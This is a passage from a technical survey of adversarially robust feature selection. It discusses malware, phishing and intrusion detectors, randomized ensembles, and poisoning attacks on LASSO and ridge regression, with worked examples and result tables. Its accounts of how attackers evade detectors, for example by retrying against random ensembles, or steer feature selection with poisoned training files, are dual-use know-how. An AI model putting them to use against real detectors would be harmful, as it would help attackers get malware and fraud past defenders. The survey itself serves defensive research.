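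Both attacks leave the script in the file but hide it from the detector, so a conserved feature is reliable only while the detector can measure it correctly. The last classifier probably withstood both attacks because it also used other features and had been trained against attacks that changed almost all of them. Tong and colleagues call this result surprising and suggest that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

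A detector retrained with real files may learn to resist only one attack program. Most of the detectors that had resisted EvadeML caught nothing when attacked by MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add, but the ones retrained with conserved features held fixed caught everything. This test was less realistic than the others because Tong and colleagues did not build the altered PDFs.

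### Windows features that can only increase

Gimenez and colleagues relied on expert knowledge from the start, hand-picking 40 features of Windows programs to resist an attacker who lacks the source code, such as a criminal who rents malware from its developer. Such an attacker can easily add sections to the program with widely available tools, but removing an imported function is much harder. The features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions, a section's total entropy (a measure of disorder), and signs of tampering such as a missing digital signature.

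Their guarantee requires that every change available to the attacker leave each feature value the same or higher, and that the classifier be monotonic, meaning that its score never falls when a feature value rises. Suppose a malicious program scores 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. Any disguised version has feature values at least as high as the original's, so it also scores at least 0.8, and the classifier still flags it. The guarantee holds however many changes the attacker makes, whereas a bound on the largest weight only limits the effect of each change.

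Many common features fail the first condition. The EMBER feature set, for instance, includes the share of each character in a program's readable text. If "a" makes up 10 of 100 characters, an attacker can lower its share to 5 percent by adding 100 other characters. A monotonic classifier trained on EMBER is therefore not guaranteed to resist evasion by added content.

Gimenez and colleagues also proved that one can rewrite any robust detector as a monotonic classifier on suitably transformed features. However, the proof builds those features from the robust detector's own scores, so it does little to help a designer who does not yet have such a detector.

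### What the guarantee costs

They measured detection by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate. AUC equals the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious program higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 50 percent. They measured robustness as the share of 200 correctly detected malware samples that none of eight automated attacks could disguise, with each attack limited to 60 seconds.

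| Classifier | AUC, EMBER | AUC, 40 manual features | Robustness, EMBER | Robustness, 40 manual features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 94.6% | 81.0% | 98.5% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 97.5% | 92.3% | 75.0% | 99.0% |
| Neural network | 91.6% | 89.9% | 82.0% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours | 88.6% | 83.7% | 0% | 93.5% |
| Monotonic gradient-boosted trees | 92.7% | 76.2% | 73.5% | 100% |
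| Monotonic neural network | 87.4% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 100% |

Gimenez and colleagues think the best compromise is the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Switching from EMBER to the manual features lowered its AUC by 1.6 percentage points and reduced the number of successful disguises from 38 to 3 out of 200. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a program according to the most similar training examples, improved most. The attacks disguised every sample when it used EMBER, but its robustness was 93.5 percent with the manual features.

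Only the two monotonic classifiers with manual features have the guarantee. The other robustness figures measure how the classifiers performed against these eight attacks, and a better attack could lower them.

The guarantee came with a large drop in AUC. With the manual features, making the classifiers monotonic lowered the AUC of the boosted trees from 92.3 to 76.2 percent and that of the neural network from 89.9 to 69.0 percent. Giving up EMBER lowered the AUC of the four ordinary classifiers by much less, between 1.6 and 5.2 points. A monotonic classifier cannot lower its score when a high feature value suggests that a program is harmless, which may explain much of the loss. An AUC of 76.2 percent means the classifier wrongly ranks nearly one in four random pairs of a malicious and a harmless program, which would be hard to accept in a malware scanner used on its own.

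The guarantee also depends on the expert's assumptions. A developer with the source code can remove imported functions, and a new tool might let other attackers do the same. Imported functions would then no longer meet the first condition, and someone would have to update the list. A list chosen by hand does not depend on the training data, but that alone does not show that it helps against poisoning.

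To see whether they could do without the expert, Gimenez and colleagues collected 1,033 examples of altered malware and kept only the EMBER features that no alteration had lowered. A random forest trained on these had an AUC of 95.2 percent and a robustness of 100 percent, both better than with the manual list. But the training examples and the test attacks came from the same software package, so the result does not show how well the selector would work against a new kind of manipulation. Their other automatic method, ERDALT, can also combine features. If attackers replace one Windows function with an equivalent one, ERDALT can learn to count both together, much as Li and Vorobeychik's equivalence classes do. It had an AUC of 93.0 percent and a robustness of 96.0 percent.

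Keeping all the EMBER features and adding the altered malware to the training data gave the random forest an AUC of 97.6 percent and a robustness of about 95 percent. A designer who expects only known attacks might reasonably prefer this approach to removing features.

### What phishers and network intruders control

In phishing detection, few features are hard for an attacker to change. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, note that attackers control most features of a web address's structure because they build the page themselves. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, scored each change by how long it would take. An attacker can change a page's links or get a new security certificate within a day, so these changes score 1 or 2. Building up traffic or waiting for a domain to age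 takes weeks or months and scores 4 or 8.

With all 30 features, four kinds of classifier were between 92.7 and 96.5 percent accurate, but the median phishing page could evade each of them at a cost of 2. Three features accounted for between 82 and 96 percent of the changes in these lowest-cost evasions.

Allagan and colleagues then kept eight features. Most were slow to change, but one was the certificate, which is easy to change. Accuracy fell to between 86.9 and 90.4 percent, and the median cost of evasion was still 2, because nearly every attack now started with the certificate. When the researchers also assumed that attackers could not make the slow features look fully legitimate, 17 to 19 percent of pages could no longer evade the three tree-based classifiers, but every page could still evade logistic regression. A single easily changed feature can therefore undo most of the benefit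 of removing the others. All six of their feature sets contained at least one such feature, so the study does not show how accurate a detector would be without any. The website data are also about a decade old, and the costs are the researchers' estimates.

Network traffic has more features that the attacker cannot change, because part of each record describes the victim's side of the exchange. Zaro assumed that attackers control what their own computer sends and when, but not how the victim answers. Under this assumption, attackers could change 42 of the 82 features. Two tree-based detectors that used all 82 still caught 99.7 percent of altered attacks when the attacker could roughly double the value of a typical feature. Zaro suspects that the detectors rely on features the attacker cannot change, but did not test this.

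The same detectors did much worse on new kinds of attack. When Zaro left one family of attacks out of the training data and tested on it, they caught an average of 76.2 and 40.2 percent of its attacks. Features that help detect a disguised version of a known attack may not help detect an unfamiliar one.

Li (2026), in *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance*, tested three language models trained to classify network flows. With all 20 fields, the models were more than 99 percent accurate on unaltered traffic but only 5 to 12 percent accurate under attack. Li then removed every field that the attacker could change, along with any field that changed as a result, such as a rate calculated from a packet count. With the remaining five fields, the models were 86 to 92 percent accurate, and the attack did not affect their accuracy because it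 did not change their input.

Li also tested one model that dropped the fields attackers control directly but kept the calculated ones. It was 94.2 percent accurate on unaltered traffic and 93.2 percent under attack, better than any of the three models with only five fields. The stricter five-field selection protects against any attack that fits Li's assumptions, but on this test it reduced accuracy more than the attack would have.

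One of the five remaining fields is flow duration, which Zaro counts among the features that attackers control. If attackers can lengthen a connection by delaying their packets, Li's guarantee no longer holds.

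## Choosing features at random

Most of the selectors described so far produce one fixed list of features, so an attacker who learns the list knows which features to alter. If the defender instead picks features at random, even an attacker who knows the whole procedure cannot tell which ones the next decision will use. This helps only if the attacker cannot alter all the candidate features at once.

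### A game over the training data

*Defending via strategic ML selection* (Farchi, Shehory and Barash, 2019) analysed this idea as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side loses the other gains. The features fall into k groups of correlated features, so the learner can use any one feature from a group with similar results. The learner picks one feature from each group to learn from, and the adversary picks one from each group to tamper with. Both sides know the groups, but neither sees the other's picks. The learner loses 1 point for every group in which both picked the same feature.

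If the learner always makes the same picks, an adversary who knows them collects k. If the learner picks at random with equal odds, the expected payment is

1/|B₁| + 1/|B₂| + … + 1/|Bₖ|

where |Bᵢ| is the number of features in group i. With two groups of two features, this is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, compared with 2 for fixed picks. The adversary cannot do better by favouring certain features, because each feature in a group has the same chance of being the learner's pick. If the adversary also picks with equal odds, the learner cannot do better either, so the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. A group with only one feature always costs the learner 1, so the defence depends on redundant features, as WAFS and SMA do.

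The tampering in this game is poisoning, because it changes the data the learner trains on. In one of Farchi and colleagues' examples, a social security agency learns from past cases who is eligible for support. An office that earns a fee for each approved application could alter the records of those cases so that the agency's model approves more people. If the office knows that the agency's selector kept home ownership and dropped income, it only has to alter the home ownership data.

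Another of their attacks targets the selector. Suppose a feature averages 10 in one class and 2 in the other, and the adversary supplies 10 percent of the examples in each class, with an average value of 6. The class averages move to 9.6 and 2.4, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 to 7.2. A selector that favors wide gaps may then drop the feature. A learner who picks at random within a group does not use such scores, so this attack cannot influence the choice. In the earlier example of poisoned emails, that learner would keep "refund" half the time whatever the attacker added. The game takes the groups as given, but if the learner works them out from correlations in the same data, the adversary might be able to distort them.

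The payoff is also a rough measure of damage, because it counts tampered features but a classifier may fail because of just one. Picking one feature at random from each of ten pairs gives five tampered features on average, and the chance that all ten are clean is 1 in 1,024.

Farchi and colleagues tested only the assumption that features in a group are interchangeable, using 1,000 small greyscale images of clothing. A support vector machine was 78.6 percent accurate with all 784 pixels and about 77 percent accurate with one random pixel from each of 250 to 300 groups. These groups contain about three pixels on average, so an adversary who corrupts one pixel per group would still hit roughly a third of the pixels in use. The experiment did not simulate an attack, so it does not show how accurate the classifier would then be.

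### When one feature is better than the other

Equal odds are right only when the features are equally useful. Suppose a learner can use one of two features, A or B. A is worth 0.9 if nobody tampers with it and B is worth 0.6, but either is worth 0 after tampering. The adversary can tamper with only one. The learner receives:

| | Adversary tampers with A | Adversary tampers with B |
|---|---|---|
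| Learner uses A | 0 | 0.9 |
| Learner uses B | 0.6 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the learner uses A. If the adversary tampers with A, the learner expects 0.6(1 − p). If the adversary tampers with B, the learner expects 0.9p. The learner can count on only the smaller of these amounts, which is largest when they are equal:

0.6(1 − p) = 0.9p, so p = 0.4

The learner guarantees an expected payoff of 0.36 by using A with probability 0.4. Choosing the features with equal probability guarantees 0.3, and always using A guarantees nothing. The learner uses the better feature less often because it is the more attractive target. In equilibrium, the adversary tampers with A 60 percent of the time.

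When nobody tampers, the random choice is worth only 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.72 on average, compared with 0.9 for always using A. If an attack occurs with probability r, and the attacker knows the learner's procedure, always using A is worth 0.9(1 − r) and the random choice is worth 0.72(1 − r) + 0.36r. The two are equal when r is one third. Below that, always using A is best, and above it, the best value of p drops straight to 0.4.

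### Targeted and indiscriminate attacks

Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, found a similarly abrupt switch when a defender chooses at random between two classifiers. Against a targeted attack, in which the attacker crafts an input that one of the classifiers will get wrong, the defender should use each classifier half the time, even if one is more accurate. Against an indiscriminate attack, which affects a broad range of inputs and isn't closely tailored to either classifier, the defender should usually use the more accurate one.

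Even against targeted attacks, the gain from choosing at random may be small. In Vorobeychik and Li's model, an attack succeeds with probability 1 − Δ/2 if the two classifiers disagree on a share Δ of inputs. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5 percent of inputs can disagree on at most 10 percent, so the attack still succeeds at least 95 percent of the time. Less accurate classifiers could disagree more often, but Vorobeychik and Li call it clearly unreasonable to choose them for that reason. If the attacker can find an input that fools both classifiers, the attack succeeds whichever one is used.

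They also tested how well an attacker could copy a spam filter by observing its decisions on Enron emails. They split the words into two sets, trained a classifier on each, and chose between them at random. The attacker's copies were less accurate than copies of a single fixed filter, but this advantage faded as the defender used more training data, probably because the two classifiers became more alike.

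A defender can randomise the threshold instead of the features, as in the game that Dritsoula and colleagues solved. Lisý (2014), in *Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification*, used error rates from a network intrusion detector and found that a random threshold forces a rational attacker to design less efficient attacks.

### A random vote among robust classifiers

The simplest way to randomise features is to switch some off at random for each input. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) explains that this has limited value because switching off many features makes the classifier less accurate, while switching off only a few will probably miss the ones the attacker changed. The study cites an attack that changed 0.0004 percent of the features. If the defender switches off a tenth of the features, a single decisive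 change still works nine times out of ten.

AREC, the ensemble in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensemble Classifiers by Diversified Feature Selection*, chooses among complete classifiers instead. It builds a list of features one at a time, using the WAFS score to pick each one, and trains a support vector machine on the list after each addition. Zhang, Li and Ren discarded the classifiers that used fewer than about half of the available features, because those with the fewest features were less accurate. For each input, AREC picks three of the remaining classifiers at random and takes a majority vote.

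The table shows hardness of evasion (the average number of features an attacker had to change) when the attacker knew everything except which three classifiers would vote. The random-subspace ensemble always uses all of its 100 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the features.

| Method | Spam, linear | PDF, linear | Digits, linear | Spam, RBF | PDF, RBF | Digits, RBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
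| Single support vector machine | 4.08 | 5.61 | 10.44 | 4.33 | 6.44 | 21.48 |
| Single classifier with WAFS | 4.41 | 9.60 | 8.00 | 4.83 | 10.44 | 14.87 |
| Random-subspace ensemble | 5.21 | 6.48 | 11.17 | 5.31 | 6.88 | 18.76 |
| AREC | 5.43 | 12.01 | 11.28 | 5.64 | 13.95 | 20.96 |

AREC did best in five of the six columns, but on digits with the RBF classifier it was slightly easier to evade than a single ordinary classifier. On digits, WAFS alone was clearly easier to evade than the ordinary classifier, which the attacks with limited knowledge had not shown. On PDF malware, WAFS alone accounts for more than half of AREC's gain over the ordinary classifier. The rest could come from the random choice, the vote or the longer feature lists. Zhang, Li and Ren did not test the same classifiers in a fixed vote, which would have separated these explanations.

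Nested lists also limit how much the random choice can hide from an attacker. Every classifier uses the features on the shortest list, so an attacker who concentrates on those can affect whichever three classifiers vote. Zhang, Li and Ren acknowledge that an attacker might infer the most important features from AREC's outputs, but think this would be hard in practice because AREC returns only a label.

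### RESSAP

Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues call their ensemble RESSAP. It ranks features by the scores described earlier: importance (from shuffling a feature's values), robustness (from adding noise to them) and the sum of the two. It then builds feature subsets of increasing size, half from the top features by combined score, a quarter by importance and a quarter by robustness. It adds noise to the training data and trains one classifier on each subset. For each new input, it picks some classifiers at random and adds up their estimated probabilities for each class. The experiment used ten classifiers, and about a third took part in each decision.

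The features in the artificial test data were random numbers with different ranges. An example counted as malicious or benign depending on whether its Euclidean length was above or below the median. The attacker could submit any number of inputs but saw only the labels. The attack, multi-line search, starts from a malicious input and uses binary search, which repeatedly halves an interval, to find where the label changes in each chosen direction.

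Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues also removed one part of the system at a time. The last column shows how often each version took more queries to evade than the ordinary support vector machine.

| Version | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | More queries than the ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary support vector machine | 94.2% | 100% | not applicable |
| Full RESSAP | 96.5% | 32.5% | 78.1% |
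| Without random choice of classifiers | 96.5% | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without added noise | 97.2% | 36.8% | 68.3% |
| Without feature selection | 91.7% | 51.5% | 61.4% |

Random choice lowered the attack's success rate by only about three percentage points, and a fixed vote among the same classifiers would have stopped almost as many attacks. Random choice had a larger effect on the number of queries.

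A feature can also have a high robustness score despite an obvious weakness. Suppose a feature is either 0 or 1, and a decision tree checks whether it is above 0.5. Noise of around 0.1 almost never changes the result, so the feature's score is close to 1, the maximum. But an attacker who can switch the feature from 1 to 0 changes the result every time.

The data are too simple to show how RESSAP would perform on real malware or spam. All ten features are independent, the attacker can change any of them freely, and one simple formula determines every label.

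### Averaging over repeated queries

Random answers can mislead an attacker who learns by probing, because a binary search continues in the wrong half of the interval after one wrong answer. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) found that giving random answers from an ensemble trained on different feature subsets reduced the effective attack rate by an average of 22.9 percent.

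*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) describes how random noise can hinder attackers who estimate a gradient by comparing a model's answers to two nearly identical inputs. Noise added to each input can hide the difference between the answers. But the defender has to keep the noise small, or it will also change decisions on ordinary inputs.

An attacker can remove much of the randomness by submitting the same input repeatedly. If an ensemble labels an input malicious 60 percent of the time, the majority label over 25 queries will be malicious about 85 percent of the time. *Output Randomization* (2021) reports that an attacker with full access to a model overcame random changes to its output by averaging over a small number of samples.

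Repeatedly querying a random ensemble may give an attacker more information than querying a fixed classifier. When a fixed classifier returns only labels, the attacker sees no sign of progress until the input crosses the boundary. With a random ensemble, the share of "malicious" answers falls as the attacker fools more of the classifiers, so the attacker can use it as a rough measure of progress.

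Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues did not test an attack that averages answers. RESSAP would still make such an attacker send more queries. The extra queries matter if the defender limits queries or watches for repeated ones, but they matter less if the attacker can run a copy of the system privately.

Some attackers can retry instead of averaging. If a disguised email fools a fifth of AREC's classifiers, it gets past a random three of them about 10 percent of the time. A spammer who sends ten copies, each facing a new random choice, has about a two-in-three chance of getting at least one through. A fixed vote among all the classifiers would block every copy.

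### Attacking every classifier at once

To attack AREC, Zhang, Li and Ren tried the average gradient of all the classifiers, the gradient of the classifier with the fewest features, and the gradient of the one with the most. The average worked best, so they used it as the optimal attack in the perfect-knowledge tests. In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed that attacking with an average gradient can make a random ensemble look safer than it is.

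Two linear classifiers that each use one feature illustrate their argument. Suppose a malicious input scores 1 on both, each classifier flags scores above 0, and the attacker can move the input a Euclidean distance of 1.2. Moving it entirely along the first feature lowers the first score to −0.2, which fools the ensemble half the time. Moving it the same distance along the average gradient, which points midway between the two features, lowers each score by only 0.85, so both classifiers still flag the input.

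Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time and looks for a change that fools the current one while keeping the total change within the limit. It keeps the new change if it lowers the ensemble's expected accuracy. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that when every classifier in a linear ensemble labels an input correctly, ARC fools at least one of them if any change within the limit can. The averaged attack has no such guarantee.

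They tested ARC on pairs of neural networks trained to resist attack, with one network chosen at random for each image. For one pair on the CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy was 61.1 percent under the averaged attack but 40.7 percent under ARC. A single network with ordinary adversarial training scored 45.7 percent under a standard attack. The pattern was the same for all five network designs and four image collections they tested, and always using the first network was safer than choosing at random.

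These networks did not use selected feature subsets, so the figures do not apply directly to AREC or RESSAP. AREC's nested classifiers share most of their features, so their gradients probably point in similar directions and averaging may lose little. But if the classifiers are that similar, a change that fools one will often fool the others, so choosing among them at random adds little protection.

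The example with two features also shows when random choice is useful. An attacker who can move a distance between 1 and about 1.41 can fool either classifier but not both, so choosing at random stops half of the attacks. Beyond 1.41, the attacker can fool both. However, a fixed classifier that adds the two scores stops every attack up to 1.41, so it is the better choice here if the defender can measure both features and the combined classifier is accurate. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) derives general conditions under which random ensembles help and a method for setting the odds of choosing each classifier.

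Neither AREC nor RESSAP is designed to resist poisoning. Like WAFS, AREC needs clean data, and Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot influence the training data or feature selection. RESSAP draws all its subsets from three rankings, so a poisoner who pushes a feature to the top of the combined ranking would get it into half of the subsets, and choosing among the classifiers at random after training would not remove the feature.

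## Poisoning LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net

Most attack-aware selectors described so far need clean training data. Xiao and colleagues studied what happens to ordinary selectors when that data is poisoned. They attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net by adding files to the training set of a PDF malware detector. None of these methods accounts for an attacker, so the experiment measures the threat that an attack-aware selector would face, but not how well it would cope.

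### Training inside the attack

All three methods choose the weights w and the constant b that minimise

(1/n) Σ ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λΩ(w)

Here f(x) = w·x + b is the score, yᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a harmless one, and the sum runs over the n training files. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty Ω, which is the only difference between the methods:

| Method | Penalty Ω(w) |
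|---|---|
| LASSO | ‖w‖₁ |
| Ridge regression | ½‖w‖₂² |
| Elastic net, with the equal mix used in the experiment | ½‖w‖₁ + ¼‖w‖₂² |

Unlike LASSO and the elastic net, ridge regression usually gives every feature a nonzero weight, so a designer who wants 30 features keeps the 30 with the largest absolute weights.

The attacker adds a file x_c whose label is fixed in advance, and chooses its feature values to maximise

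(1/m) Σ ½(f(x̂ⱼ) − ŷⱼ)² + λΩ(w)

The sum runs over m clean files that the attacker has. The formula is the learner's, but the attacker wants its value to be large. The attacker also leaves the added file out of the sum, because the detector will not have to classify that file later. The added file affects the result only through w and b, which the learner fits to data that include it.

The attacker therefore has to train the detector on a candidate file to find out how much damage it does. This makes poisoning a bilevel problem, with the learner's minimisation nested inside the attacker's maximisation. The attacker moves first and has to anticipate the training, which reverses the order of the Stackelberg games against evasion, where the defender had to anticipate the attacker.

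The attacker's objective includes the penalty on the weights, so an attack scores higher if it makes the weights larger, even when the detector makes no more mistakes. *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) leaves the penalty out of a similar attack because it is part of the defender's training and does not measure the attacker's success.

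### How one file moves the weights

Trying every possible file would take far too long, so the attack starts from some file and changes it in small steps that increase the damage. This requires knowing how each step will change the weights. Xiao and colleagues work this out from the optimality conditions of the training problem. When training has finished, the slope of the learner's objective is zero with respect to every weight. If the attacker moves the added file slightly, the weights must shift just enough to bring the slopes back to zero. Differentiating the conditions gives a set of linear equations whose solution is the rate at which each weight changes.

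A detector with one feature shows how this works. Suppose five malicious files have a feature value of 1 and five harmless files have a value of −1. With no penalty and b fixed at zero, the optimality condition is

Σ (wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ = 0

so w = Σxᵢyᵢ / Σxᵢ² = 10/10 = 1. The attacker now adds a file with the value x_c and the label "harmless". The weight becomes

w = (10 − x_c) / (10 + x_c²)

If x_c is 1, the weight falls to 9/11, or about 0.818. Differentiating the optimality condition gives the rate of change at that point:

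dw/dx_c = (y_c − 2x_c w) / (10 + x_c²) = (−1 − 1.636) / 11 ≈ −0.24

Raising x_c from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower the weight by about 0.024, to 0.794. Retraining on the changed file gives 8.9/11.21, which is also 0.794, so the attacker could have predicted the result without retraining.

Files with more extreme values do more damage. In this example, a file with a value of 5 lowers the weight to 0.14, and one with a value of 10 lowers it to zero, which removes the feature. In the PDF experiment, Xiao and colleagues capped each keyword count at 20 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. They note that without a cap, an attacker could add any number of keywords and influence training arbitrarily.

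LASSO needs extra care because the l1 norm has a kink at zero. Its slope is +1 for a positive weight and −1 for a negative one, but at zero any value in between is valid. Exploring all these values would make the attack much slower, so Xiao and colleagues use the one value that satisfies the optimality condition for the trained model.

When there are several attack files, the algorithm moves one at a time, updates the weights, and cycles through the files until the damage stops growing. Returning to earlier files lets it adjust them to work together. It keeps feature values within their permitted range, as the simulated attacks in WAFS do.

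Like those simulated attacks, the search may miss the best solution, so the measured damage is a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Costa and colleagues reformulated the problem of poisoning logistic regression in a way that gives much tighter upper limits on the possible damage. In their tests on eight datasets, however, it was still hard to prove that an attack was the best possible.

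### The PDF experiment

Xiao and colleagues collected 5,993 malicious and 5,951 harmless PDF files and, like Zhang and colleagues, used the counts of 114 keywords as features. They drew 300 files for training and 5,000 for testing, and repeated this five times. They tuned λ separately for each method. The attacker with perfect knowledge had the actual training files, while the one with limited knowledge had 300 other files.

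Without an attack, every method had a very small error rate. As the attacker added more poisoned files, LASSO's error rate rose from about 2 percent to about 20 percent. The elastic net and ridge regression did slightly better. Error rates were highest when poisoned files made up 20 percent of the training set, with 75 files added to the original 300.

For comparison, a cruder attack copied random training files and gave them the wrong label. It did much less damage, so most of the effect came from the choice of feature values rather than from mislabelling alone.

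Attackers with limited knowledge did about as well as those with perfect knowledge, so keeping the training data secret gave little protection. However, the test favoured the attacker because the substitute files were a random sample from the same collection as the real training set. A malware writer who had to gather files from another source might get a less accurate copy of the detector.

A poisoner can alter a PDF more freely than an evader can, because a poisoned PDF only has to enter the training set with the intended label, while a disguised one must still infect the computer of whoever opens it.

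### Measuring the change in selection

The error rate does not show how much the attack changed the choice of features. To measure this, Xiao and colleagues compared the features selected with and without poisoning, using the index from Kuncheva's *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. Kuncheva designed the index because, even without an attacker, repeated runs of forward selection on different random splits of the same data can select quite different features.

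Counting shared features is not enough, because two large subsets overlap even if someone picks them at random. If each subset contains k of the d available features, random picks share k²/d features on average. Kuncheva's index subtracts this amount:

I = (r − k²/d) / (k − k²/d)

Here r is the number of features the two subsets share. The index is 1 when the subsets are identical, close to 0 when their overlap is about what chance would produce, and negative when they overlap less than that. Its minimum is −1, which occurs only when each subset contains half of the features and the two share none.

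With 114 keywords and 30 selected, the overlap expected by chance is 900/114, or about 7.9. If the two subsets share 12 keywords, the index is

(12 − 7.9) / (30 − 7.9) ≈ 0.19

| Keywords shared out of 30 | Index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.19 |
| 8 | about 0 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

With 50 keywords selected, sharing 22 would also give an index of about 0, although it might look like substantial agreement.

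Xiao and colleagues calculated the index for the top 30 and the top 50 keywords. For LASSO, it fell almost to zero when poisoned files made up less than 5 percent of the training data, or at most 15 files added to 300. The elastic net's index also fell quickly, while ridge regression was more robust. An attacker can therefore disrupt the selection with far fewer files than are needed to raise the error rate to 20 percent.

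The index makes the result look somewhat worse than it is. It counts a swap between two nearly identical keywords as a full disagreement, even if the detector works just as well afterwards. Xiao and colleagues also averaged it over pairs of selections from different runs, so ordinary differences between random samples of 300 files lower it too. Neither effect explains why the index fell so steeply as the attacker added files.

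An index of zero means that the poisoned selection has no more in common with the clean one than a random selection would. It does not show that the attacker chose the features, so the paper's conclusion that attackers can "completely control" the selected subset goes further than the evidence. The attack was designed only to maximise the detector's loss.

### Why sparse selectors suffer most

These results seem to conflict with the l1 penalty's reputation for making models robust. Xiao and colleagues explain the conflict by separating two sources of error. Variance is the error that comes from the chance make-up of the training sample, while bias is the systematic error that remains on average across samples. LASSO uses fewer features, which reduces variance but increases bias.

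This trade-off is worthwhile when the disturbances in the data are random, because they point in different directions and partly cancel out. But poisoned files all push the model in the direction the attacker chose, which adds bias that a smaller feature set does not reduce. Xiao and colleagues point out that evasion also changes data systematically, and that sparse classifiers have been found more vulnerable to it too.

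They suggest that ridge regression did best because it keeps more features and spreads the weight more evenly, so each training file has less influence on the selection. If two keywords almost always occur together and one is a slightly better sign of malware, LASSO may give all the weight to the better one, and a few poisoned files can then reverse the choice. Ridge regression gives the two keywords similar weights before and after the attack. The attack may still change which keyword ranks higher, but it hardly changes the detector's scores.

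The explanation is plausible but untested, because Xiao and colleagues did not measure bias and variance separately. They list this as future work. The three methods differed much less in error rate than in how stable their feature selections were. A designer who cares only about accuracy would gain little by replacing LASSO with ridge regression, at least on this task.

Keeping more features may also make a model easier to poison. *The poison of dimensionality* (2024) analyses how much control a poisoner can gain over linear and logistic regression. Without defences or limits on feature values, a single poisoned example can produce any model the attacker wants, whatever the number of features. Limits on the values prevent this, but the analysis suggests that the attacker regains full control once the number of features reaches the order of (H/P)², where H is the number of honest examples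 and P the number of poisoned ones.

The threshold falls quickly as the attacker adds files. With 300 honest files, (H/P)² is 400 for 15 poisoned files but only 16 for 75. The result leaves out a constant factor, so these values cannot be compared directly with the 114 keywords.

This is consistent with the PDF experiment, where LASSO and ridge regression both started from the same 114 keywords and the poisoner could influence every keyword's weight. A shorter list might limit a poisoner if the designer chose it without the poisoned data, for example by hand. If a selector derives the list from the poisoned data, the attacker has a chance to influence which features are on it.

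### Wrecking the selection and steering it

If an attacker raises a detector's error rate from 2 to 20 percent, anyone who tests the detector on a few hundred trustworthy files will notice. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, argue that real attackers will try to avoid being noticed, because a defender who detects poisoning may discard the whole training set. The most damaging files also tend to differ most from clean data, which makes them easier to find.

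Xiao and colleagues describe an integrity attack that slightly changes the selected subset of features to make later evasion easier. This attack would be harder to notice because the detector still performs well on ordinary files. In the PDF case, an attacker who can add keywords but not remove them would want the selector to choose keywords that are common in harmless files and rare in malware. The attacker could then add those keywords to a malicious file.

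They did not test this attack, and their formula would need a different objective to produce it. The attacker would have to lower the hardness of evasion while keeping the error on clean files small, so each candidate file would require simulated evasion attacks as well as retraining. That would take more computation than the attack they ran. The rise in LASSO's error rate therefore doesn't show how easily a poisoner could prepare an evasion.

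Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, came closer to steering. Their attacker decides which features to promote, which to suppress and which to leave alone, and minimises

Σ sᵢwᵢ² − Σ eᵢwᵢ² + Σ μᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ⁰)²

The first sum covers the features the attacker wants to suppress, the second those to promote, and the third those to leave alone. Here wᵢ⁰ is the weight before the attack, and the positive constants sᵢ, eᵢ and μᵢ set how much each feature matters to the attacker. Keeping the other weights close to their old values makes the attack harder to detect.

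As in the attack by Xiao and colleagues, the attacker's optimization problem contains LASSO's training problem. The l1 penalty has a kink at zero, so Li, Lai and Cui replace it with a smooth approximation that they make more and more exact. The gradient then exists even for a feature with a weight of zero, and the attacker can use it to bring that feature into the model.

Their attacker is much more powerful than the one in the PDF experiment. It sees the whole dataset, knows the model, and can alter every existing record, as long as the total change stays within a budget. It can change the feature values, the values the model is meant to predict, or both. Someone who has broken into a database or a network of sensors might have this much power, but a malware writer who can only submit new files does not.

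In one test, Li, Lai and Cui used LASSO to predict the octane rating of petrol from the intensity of light at 401 wavelengths. They trained the model on 80 percent of their 60 samples. The attacker tried to suppress two wavelengths, leave two others unchanged and promote the rest. The attack removed much of the weight on the first two, barely changed the weights on the second two, and brought two wavelengths that LASSO had ignored into the model. On the test samples, R², the share of the variation in octane ratings that the model explains, fell from 0.979 to 0.694.

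Another test used climate records from 403 places in the ocean, with six measurements from each, to predict the temperature in Brazil. The selector was a version of LASSO that groups features by location. Before the attack, it gave the most weight to a location just off the Brazilian coast. The attacker suppressed that location and promoted another, and R² fell from 0.55 to 0.37. Someone reading the poisoned model would have misjudged which part of the ocean is connected with Brazil's weather.

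The attack also worked on a simulated array of 30 sensors that used LASSO to find where signals came from. Li, Lai and Cui changed only the sensor readings, yet they hid one of four real sources and created a false one while leaving the other three almost the same. The altered readings looked like they contained ordinary noise.

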